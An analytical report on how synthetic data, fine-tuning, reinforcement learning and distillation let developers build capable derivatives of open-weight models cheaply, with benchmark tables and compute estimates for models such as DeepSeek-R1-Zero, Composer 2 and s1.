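| Dataset | Method | Gain in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CraneMath | Qwen3 rewrites mathematical web pages | 18.5 on MATH, 27.4 on GSM8K (school mathematics) | The model before this training |
| TinyMATH | A model writes 100 variants of each of 7,500 problems, with solutions | 13.2 on MATH, 13.9 on GSM8K | The model before this training |
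| Meta-reasoning | Two OpenAI models write out reasoning for tasks such as debugging | About 14 in mathematics, 14 and 20 on two programming tests | The same training with other mathematics and code |
| Program-verifiable | Two OpenAI models solve generated tasks, and Python programs reject wrong answers | 1–2 in mathematics and code | The same training with other mathematics and code |

The first two gains look larger partly because they include the improvement that any extra training would bring. TinyMATH also starts from the MATH benchmark's own practice problems, so its data closely resembles the test. The comparison for the meta-reasoning data is fairer and the gain is still large, but that data is distilled from stronger models.

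The developers tested five synthetic subsets of Nemotron, a public dataset, and dropped four because they performed worse than natural text. A midtraining mix weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 3.5 points higher in mathematics than the final mix but 7.8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology.

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), on a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes a test of rewriting training text. High-quality text is scarce, and repeating it many times brings diminishing returns. The team trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% on SimpleQA, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewritten versions gave 28.9%. The facts were the same each time, so the gain came from the varied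 wording. In the full training run, the team rewrote each body of text at most twice. The team does not say how many of the 15.5 trillion pre-training tokens were synthetic.

Rewriting can take little compute because it does not need a strong model. *It's All Training* (2026), a study of fully synthetic training by the French company PleIAs and several universities, cites earlier research in which making the rewriter larger than about 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns. A rewriter of that size uses about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token. Training Kimi K2, which uses 32 billion parameters for each token, takes about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so rewriting a token would add about 3% to the compute for training on it once.

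Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 successor to K2, gets about 2.5 times as much from its compute. *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the gain to changes in architecture, training and data together, so the contribution of synthetic data is unknown.

### Generated practice environments

Agents learn by attempting tasks, but real websites and business software are awkward to practise on, so developers increasingly have models build the practice environments too. For Kimi K2, the Kimi Team collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones. Models then wrote tasks, each with explicit success criteria, for thousands of simulated agents. During each attempt, one model played the user and a simulator returned the tools' responses. A model judged each attempt against the criteria, and the team trained only on those that passed. For programming tasks, the team ran real code because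 simulations are less accurate.

*K2-Horizon*, a November 2026 report on a different model family, describes a pipeline that starts from only the name of a field, such as flight booking. The pipeline first maps which tools need other tools' output, then makes each task a path through that map, so no task can call for a tool that does not exist.

Building environments takes very little compute. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), the methods tested needed between 2.27 million and 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 working environments, and roughly half of the candidate tasks were left out of the final set. Generating that many tokens with a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would take at most about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP. Having the student attempt the tasks repeatedly takes more compute than building the environments. If another model simulates the tools, each response it generates adds to that compute.

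Skills learned in generated environments can carry over to real ones. *Fara-1.5* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to operate websites, partly in six synthetic environments that stood in for sites that require a login. An earlier model trained only on the open internet succeeded at 18.8% of the tasks in these environments. The new model did much better and approached the GPT-5.4-based system that had produced its training examples. In a separate test, training in imitations of four real websites improved performance on the live sites. Because the new model was distilled from a stronger system, these results do not show that a student can surpass its teacher in a generated environment.

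*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviews technical reports on Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and other models, and finds that synthetic data is central to the models' reinforcement learning for agents. The developers have not released the datasets or described in detail how they made them, so outsiders cannot estimate how much compute this took.

### Does training on model output degrade models?

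A common objection to synthetic data is that models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation, an effect called model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions an obscure fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, a successor trained only on these documents cannot learn the fact or pass it on.

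*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, fine-tuned a new copy on that, and repeated the process. Errors built up until the later models wrote repetitive nonsense. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the degradation was minor.

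Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether replacing data causes model collapse. Their models got worse when each round's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but performance held steady when they added it to the original data and everything generated since. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates, however many rounds follow. Accumulating data is closer to how developers work, because they keep their old datasets and filter new ones. Neither experiment used a checker, which would remove many of the accumulated errors but would not restore missing content.

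Lack of variety can be a problem even in a single round. *It's All Training* reports that one large model, prompted with rotating instructions, kept producing similar questions. The team instead fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model to write questions to randomly drawn specifications of type, difficulty, language and style. They based each question on a passage from a fixed collection, mostly Wikipedia articles, and generated almost 80 billion tokens in all.

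A 600-million-parameter model trained only on this data beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. The three models used nearly equal training compute, but the comparison did not count the compute used to generate the data. If a 12-billion-parameter model generated all the text, that took about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the 600-million-parameter model on it. The model trained on the synthetic data did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, which its narrow set of sources did not cover.

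## Fine-tuning open-weight models built by others

A derivative of an open-weight model usually keeps the base's architecture, vocabulary and number of parameters, so generating each token takes as much compute as it does with the base. It also starts with what the base learned in pre-training. Further training then adjusts the weights, mostly by small amounts, though these can still change the model's behaviour a great deal. When Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained a trillion-parameter model, the changes from each step of reinforcement learning compressed to a few gigabytes, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The whole model would take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

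### Four ways to alter a model

Continued pre-training is more next-token prediction on new text, often from one field. It is the usual way to add knowledge to a model, and the compute it takes varies widely. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that the further training on mathematics that produced Google's language model Minerva took less than 10% of the compute used to train its base model. Moonshot, by contrast, seems to have used about as much compute to turn Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5 as to train K2.

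Supervised fine-tuning on example answers usually takes far less compute than pre-training. To make its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its DeepSeek-V3 base model on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that these contain roughly 6.4 billion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so two passes over the examples took about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of V3's pre-training compute.

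The compute used for reinforcement learning, relative to training the base model, now varies too much for any share to be typical. It was about 1% in one famous case from early 2025. Some products built in 2026 used more compute for further training, much of it reinforcement learning, than had been used to train their base models.

Weight merging involves no training at all. A developer takes two derivatives of the same base and averages their parameters:

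w = λ × w₁ + (1 − λ) × w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the values of one parameter in the two models, and λ is the weight given to the first model. Merging takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, or 3N FLOP for a model with N parameters. This is half the 6N FLOP needed to train on a single token, yet the merged model can combine the skills of two specialized models whose training was compute-intensive. Erben and colleagues include merging among the techniques that need their own rule for attributing compute.

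### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek also used V3 to test how much reinforcement learning could do alone. It skipped supervised fine-tuning and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek had built the base itself, but it had also published the weights, so another company with enough chips could have tried the same thing. The company used GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes each training step:

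1. The model received 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each.
2. A program checked the final answer or ran the code against tests. It also gave credit for following the required format.
3. The program scored each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. Training adjusted the weights to favour the higher-scoring answers, with a penalty that discouraged the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

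If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and only correctness counts, each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore matters a lot, because one that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts would produce at least one right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16, while one that succeeds in 15.6% of attempts would do so in 93%.

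V3 started at 15.6% on AIME 2024, the competition mathematics test. After 10,400 steps, R1-Zero scored 77.9%, or 86.7% when it wrote 16 answers and gave the most common one. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, its score rose from about 55% to 90%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times as common as it learned to recheck its work. The answers also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 with more fine-tuning and two more rounds of reinforcement learning.

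A better-known version of this result appears in Epoch AI's joint essay with Google DeepMind writers, which gives the improvement as 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps, for a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. The scores differ only modestly from DeepSeek's later figures, but the compute estimate is far too high. It comes from Epoch AI's January 2025 analysis, which multiplied the number of steps, answers per step, average answer length, 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter. DeepSeek had not yet disclosed that it used 512 answers per step, so Epoch AI took a figure of 65,536 from the company's earlier work and flagged this as the biggest uncertainty in the calculation.

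The table shows the share recalculated using V3's pre-training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The last row relies on Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which assumes that chips reach 5–20% of their rated speed in reinforcement learning and 15–35% in pre-training.

| Basis of the estimate | Reinforcement learning, FLOP | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
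| 8,000 steps, 65,536 answers each, 4,000 tokens per answer | 6.1 × 10^23 | 19% |
| 10,400 steps, 512 answers each, 4,000 tokens per answer | 6.3 × 10^21 | 0.2% |
| The same, with 10,000 tokens per answer | 1.6 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
| 101,000 GPU hours at 5–20% of rated speed | 1.8–7.2 × 10^22 | 0.5–2.2% |

The main remaining uncertainty is answer length in the first method and chip efficiency in the second. Both methods give a share of around 1%, within a factor of a few. The share is higher in GPU hours, at 3.8%, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, gives about 5%, but that includes the later work on R1. None of these figures covers DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a smaller model. Even so, R1-Zero is stronger evidence for low-compute gains than is usually suggested. An outside company that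 did the same to V3 would be far below the one-third threshold at which the EU treats a modifier as a provider.

### Composer 2 and other heavily trained derivatives

Cursor released Composer 2, a programming agent, in March 2026 without naming its base model. A developer who intercepted the product's traffic found a model name that pointed to Kimi K2.5, and the company confirmed it within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, then said that about a quarter of the total compute came from the base and the rest, about three times as much, from Cursor's own training.

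Cursor first continued pre-training on mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning on software tasks in copies of its product's environment. It compared the result with Moonshot's released version of Kimi K2.5, which was already a capable agent. Where Moonshot or OpenAI had published a different score for its own model, the table shows that score in brackets.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
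|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0% | 61.3% | 63.9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 47.3% (50.8%) | 61.7% | 66.5% (75.1%) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fixing reported bugs) | 65.1% (73.0%) | 73.7% | 76.8% |

Composer 2 improved greatly over its base model on Cursor's private test, which most resembles the training tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 8.6 points above the base model's score as measured by Cursor, but only 0.7 points above the score measured by Moonshot. Composer 2 came close to the leading models of the time in coding, but these scores do not show that it improved in any other field.

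Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, also started from Kimi K2.5, but Cursor trained it further. Cursor published a chart of the compute used, and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* gives the split as 85% for Cursor's own training, 7.5% for Kimi K2 and 7.5% for the additional training that produced K2.5. Cursor therefore used 5.7 times as much compute as went into the base model. Digital Applied reports that an earlier model in the series, Composer 1.5, had already used more compute for post-training than its base used for pre-training, after Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold.

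These shares allow a rough estimate of training compute in FLOP. Pre-training Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. If that is 7.5% of Composer 2.5's total, the total is about 4 × 10^25, of which Cursor added 3.4 × 10^25. By the same reasoning, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10^25. Both derivatives would then be well above the EU's 10^25 threshold, while Kimi K2 would be below it.

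The estimate depends on what Cursor counted. If its shares refer to GPU hours, Cursor's share of the FLOP would be smaller, because reinforcement learning uses GPUs less efficiently. If Cursor's training were half as efficient as Moonshot's, three quarters of the GPU hours would amount to 60% of the FLOP, still more than the base model's share. Cursor also had an interest in a high number, because Robinson gave the figure in response to criticism that Composer 2 was merely someone else's model.

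### New capability, or better use of the old?

Researchers disagree about whether further training gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones easier to use, which is known as elicitation. If further training only elicits existing abilities, testing the base model thoroughly should reveal most of what any derivative could do, and the base model's training compute remains a fair guide to the capabilities of the whole family. If it adds new abilities, the derivatives need tests of their own.

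Researchers can investigate this by letting a model attempt each problem many times. Average accuracy is the share of single attempts that succeed, and best-of-K is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in K attempts. A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 80%, average accuracy rises sharply but best-of-64 barely changes, as expected if training elicits an ability the base model already had. For best-of-K to rise much, the model would have to start solving problems that the base model never solves.

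The *Composer 2 Technical Report* summarises a growing body of research in which reinforcement learning mostly concentrated probability on solutions the model could already reach, sometimes making its answers less varied. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of the internal mechanisms of fine-tuned models. One found that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had for keeping track of the people and objects in a text. The other, which used artificial tasks, found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities and typically added a minimal transformation on top of them. Both studies predate reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero, so they are better evidence about light fine-tuning than about training at that scale.

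Cursor got a different result with Composer 2, whose average accuracy and best-of-K both rose during reinforcement learning, on held-out problems and on CursorBench tasks. The model was solving problems that it had previously failed on all K attempts. This could still be elicitation, since the earlier model might have solved them in ten thousand attempts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning enables tasks the model could not do before with any amount of inference compute.

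R1-Zero fits either account. V3 could already solve some competition problems and more than half of the hardest MATH problems, so part of the gain must have come from doing reliably what it had done occasionally. But the model almost never checked its own work at the start of training, and parts of that habit appeared late, with the word "wait" becoming common only after step 8,000.

The training method also limits the performance a model can reach. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU hours to compare methods, mainly on one 8-billion-parameter model. Performance levelled off with each method, but at different heights. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved, with the same base model and data. A derivative that stops improving may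 therefore have reached the limit of its training method rather than of its base model. The base model also matters, since a larger model in the study had a higher ceiling.

Continued pre-training is harder to describe as elicitation, because the new text can contain facts that were not in the base model's training data. Cursor tested its effect by continuing to pre-train a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of compute, then giving each version the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards.

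*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concludes that elicitation is likely to be the right description only for lighter post-training, which seems the best reading of the evidence so far. The distinction between eliciting abilities and teaching new ones may also matter less for long tasks. An agent that has to complete 100 steps in a row, each succeeding independently 95% of the time, will finish 0.6% of its tasks. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.5%, the agent will finish 61%, even though it has learned no new step.

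### Why the compute ratio is a poor guide

R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME over its base model, using around 1% of the compute used to train that base. Composer 2 used about three times its base model's training compute and gained between 1 and 25 points, depending on the test and on who scored the base. Points on different benchmarks are not equivalent, but the difference between the two results is far too large for that to explain all of it.

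Part of the reason is where each model started. V3-Base had only been pre-trained, so the most productive reinforcement learning was still to come. Moonshot had already collected many of those gains by the time Cursor took over. Khatri and colleagues express the general pattern as a curve:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the amount that produces half of the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, using C_mid brings 50% of the gain, and ten times as much brings 91%. The next tenfold increase adds 8 percentage points. The same amount of added compute can therefore have a large or small effect, depending on how much has already been used.

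The kind of training also matters. OpenAI's o1 scored 95% on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 50% for GPT-4o, which is probably its base model. Epoch AI argue that the additional compute would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training.

The ratio also depends on how efficiently the original developer trained the base model. Llama 3 70B performs considerably worse than DeepSeek-V3 but took about twice as much compute to train, so an identical fine-tuning run would have about half the ratio on the Llama model.

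Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that US rules should count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They based this on evidence that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute improved a model's performance by about 2%. The three model families they plotted were early ones, and two were trained only to follow instructions. R1-Zero achieved far more with less than a tenth of that share of compute, so a cut-off derived from the older models would not have counted its fine-tuning.

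### How fast reinforcement learning has grown

OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training in general was growing tenfold every three to five months, or at least 250-fold a year, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

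Growth at that rate cannot last long. A stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after two tenfold increases, which would take six to ten months. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total supply of chips, unless the developer cuts back on pre-training. Ord similarly argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the early increases for OpenAI's reasoning models were possible only because they began from a very low base. He estimates that matching the benefit of using 100 times more compute when running a model takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reply that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the training has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

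The growth of reinforcement learning had not visibly slowed at the start of 2026. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to increases in reinforcement learning. Research training runs have grown too. Khatri and colleagues' largest single run took 100,000 GPU hours, about as many as R1-Zero, though it used newer chips and trained a much smaller model.

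Cursor now plans to move beyond derivatives. It announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Robinson later linked the decision to remaining weaknesses in Composer 2.5, according to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of his talk. The new model would also learn from much more than code.

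## Reasoning models distilled from small sets of examples

In January 2025, two projects showed that brief fine-tuning can turn an ordinary open-weight model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, and a group based mainly at Stanford used 1,000. Both started with a model that another company had pre-trained and trained it to predict a stronger model's written reasoning, token by token. The method combines distillation, synthetic data and fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning takes very little compute.

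### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on the dataset it had built for R1. About 600,000 of the examples are reasoning problems, according to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 examples cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The examples average 5,355 tokens and total 4.3 billion. DeepSeek trained each model on them two or three times, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

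DeepSeek also fine-tuned its own V3 base model on the same examples as a step towards R1, so the table shows how fine-tuning on one dataset affected seven base models. LiveCodeBench consists of problems from programming websites.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (intermediate R1) | 74.0% | 95.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 78.1% | 95.4% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
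| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but about half as high in programming. Both it and the 7-billion-parameter student started from Qwen models already specialised in mathematics. All the students were trained on the same examples, so the 49-point spread in their AIME scores comes from their base models.

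DeepSeek then tested whether the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model could learn to reason without a teacher. It trained the model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
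| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

On every test, the distilled model scored higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning, and it probably took less compute to train. By the 6ND formula, training the distilled model took 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The reinforcement learning run generated about 5 million answers. If those averaged 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, the range used earlier for R1-Zero, the run took 5–13 × 10^21 FLOP. These figures leave out the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher, which probably took more compute than either run.

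The result also comes from one base model and one training recipe. Reinforcement learning did better in 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues, though they compared it with on-policy distillation and used smaller students. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME. Another attempt, on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, reached 22.3%, less than half the score of the distilled model of that size.

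### s1 and LIMO

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest recipe that would still produce a strong reasoning model:

1. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and an answer for each.
2. They removed badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve. That left 24,496.
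3. They chose 1,000 of these across some 50 fields, favouring questions on which Gemini had reasoned at length.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples five times over, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers also used a technique called budget forcing when running the model. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program blocks the stop and inserts the word "Wait", which often makes the model recheck its work. Fine-tuning raised the score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%, and budget forcing raised it further to 56.7%. With both, the model also gained 9 points on MATH-500 and about 11 on GPQA Diamond.

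The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7% on AIME, and a set chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, no better than the model before fine-tuning. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 56 times as many GPU hours. Only 53.6% of the teacher's answers in the final 1,000-example set were correct, yet the student gained 23 points from it. The student seems to have learned to reason at length and check its work using mathematics it had already learned, and probably did not learn new mathematics from the set.

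*LIMO* (2025) turns this idea into a general hypothesis that a few good demonstrations can bring out even very complex reasoning, provided that pre-training has already supplied the relevant knowledge. Its model, fine-tuned on 817 examples, scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. According to the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025), the team picked the questions for difficulty, generality and range of knowledge, and the solutions for clear structure and careful checking.

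Muennighoff and colleagues agree that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability from pre-training. They also found that the original Qwen model could not catch up with the fine-tuned one by answering each question 64 times and taking the most common answer, so the ability was hard to reach without the extra training. Recent base models may also have been trained on reasoning traces during pre-training. DeepSeek ran one of its reinforcement learning experiments on a model released before OpenAI's o1 so that the model's data could not have included such traces. The s1 and LIMO results may therefore reflect what Alibaba put into Qwen2.5 as much as the power of 1,000 examples.

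Fine-tuning on small sets may also work less well for small models. *LIMR* (2025) applied the same selective approach to reinforcement learning and found that training on 1,389 well-chosen problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523. It also found reinforcement learning particularly effective compared with fine-tuning for smaller models with limited data.

### What a few dollars pay for

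The compute used to train s1 follows from figures in its paper. The examples contain 4.7 million tokens, the model has 32 billion parameters, and training passed over the data five times:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.7 × 10^6) × 5 ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

This figure is consistent with the hardware's capacity. At full rated speed, the chips could have performed about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in the run's 7 GPU hours. The estimate is 18% of that, which is normal for training.

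The paper describes the base model's pre-training data only as "trillions of tokens". Alibaba says it pre-trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning s1 | 6 × 32 billion × 4.7 million × 5 | 4.5 × 10^18 |
| Writing the 59,029 traces, if the teacher were the size of the student | 2 × 32 billion × 213 million | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 2 or 3 | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 |
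| Pre-training the Qwen base | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |

Pre-training took about 770,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning s1. Even if Alibaba had pre-trained on only 2 trillion tokens, the ratio would be about 85,000. At about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per question, answering fewer than 10,000 AIME questions with s1 would use as much compute as the whole fine-tuning run.

DeepSeek assumes that renting the similar H800 chip costs $2 per GPU hour. At that rate, fine-tuning s1 would have cost $14. Other projects from the same months advertised comparable costs, including Sky-T1, a student model trained on 17,000 examples and announced with the phrase "o1-preview performance in $450 budget".

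Such a price covers only the final training run. For s1, it leaves out the 213 million tokens that Gemini generated, the attempts by two Qwen models at more than 50,000 questions, and the experiments used to choose which 1,000 examples to keep. One of those experiments, training on the full set, took 394 GPU hours. Larger projects use far more compute to produce data. The Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU hours to generate synthetic data, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

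The price also excludes the cost of training the two models the run relied on, Gemini and the Qwen base. Google has not disclosed what it took to train Gemini, but DeepSeek has published figures for R1, which rewrote the reasoning for the same 1,000 questions for s1.1, released a week after s1. DeepSeek puts the cost of turning V3 into R1 at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, including R1-Zero and the dataset. R1-Zero's share equaled 3.8% of the GPU hours used to pre-train V3, which implies that pre-training V3 took about 2.7 million hours, or $5.3 million at the same rate. The Qwen base took about as much computation as V3.

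s1.1 stays below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if the count includes the compute used to train its base (Qwen), its teacher (R1) and its teacher's base (DeepSeek-V3). Pre-training took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen and 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, a total of 6.8 × 10^24, and R1's reinforcement learning adds only about 1% to that.

### Do students match their teachers?

Before reasoning models existed, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined open models trained on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT. These models imitated the style of those systems and followed instructions better, which was enough to mislead human raters, but they fell short on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. The paper concluded that companies with powerful base models could keep their advantage.

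Results from distilled reasoning models contradict part of that conclusion, since these models gained most in problem solving and programming. One reason is that their base models are better. Another is that they are trained on long traces showing how the teacher reached its answers, instead of on finished answers. The traces need to be complete. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them, the model's AIME score fell from 50% to 30%, and it reasoned for three times as long because too few of its training examples reached an answer.

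However, claims that a student matches its teacher often rest on very little evidence. The s1 paper says that its model "nearly matches" its teacher, Gemini, on AIME 2024, with 56.7% against 60.0%. The test has 30 problems, so s1 solved 17 and Gemini 18. The team had no Gemini scores for the other two tests because of an error in Google's interface. s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics but trailed it by 14 points on GPQA Diamond.

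DeepSeek's student models are a better test. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student came within 1.4 points of the version of R1 that generated its training examples. It trailed by 8.6 points in science and 6.3 in programming. The V3 base model, trained on the same text, equalled or slightly exceeded the teacher on most tests, perhaps because wrong answers had been filtered out. So a student can match its teacher if its base model is about as good as the teacher's.

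AIME 2025 offers a check on leaked test questions, because the competition took place after the first s1 model came out. Muennighoff and colleagues collected scores for both years:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | Not disclosed | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 800,000 | 79.8% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student | 800,000 | 58.3% | 49.6% |
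| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3% | 44.6% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 36.7% |

s1 lost 20 points on the new problems, far more than R1 or o3-mini. Leaked questions in its training set are an unlikely cause, since s1.1 used the same questions and lost less than 7 points. R1's reasoning seems to have taught something more general than Gemini's did. With 30 problems a year, though, chance alone can move a score by 9 points in either direction, and the method of testing matters as well. DeepSeek reports 72.6% on AIME 2024 for the student that scores 58.3% in this table.

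DeepSeek's student and s1.1 both learned from R1, and both started from versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek's student trained on 800 times as many examples, yet the two score about the same on all four tests that Muennighoff and colleagues report. The additional 799,000 examples seem to have added little for this kind of problem. That may not hold for programming, which made up a quarter of DeepSeek's data but was not covered by these tests.

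Factual knowledge is still the weak point, as it was in 2023. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens are about 0.02% of the number used to pre-train Qwen2.5, and most of them are mathematics and code, so a student model has little chance to learn new facts from them. Reasoning for longer does not make up for this. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models, including DeepSeek's students, whose reasoning the researchers lengthened by inserting "Wait" up to 12 times.

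The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher. This is true of plain copying, but a student model can outperform its teacher on particular tests, as phi-4 did in mathematics.

### Agents need more examples

Good scores in mathematics are weak evidence that a model can do work that takes many steps. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba distilled from its larger models, scores 74% on AIME 2024. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, found that it averaged only 10.2% on seven tests of agentic work, and 2.2% on one of them, the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0.

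DeepSeek's dataset contained little of this kind of work. Nearly all of its 800,000 examples consist of one question and one answer. DeepSeek acknowledged at the time that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. The dataset gave the models distilled from R1 no examples of a model running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next.

Raoof and colleagues built a dataset that shows this. It extends *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which studied how to build training data for reasoning models. Both projects found that the choice of questions is among the most important decisions and that the choice of teacher model also matters. The new dataset holds 100,000 records of GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, working on software and system administration tasks. The team kept only records with at least five turns.

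| Test | Qwen3-32B | After training on 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 29.1% | 54.0% |
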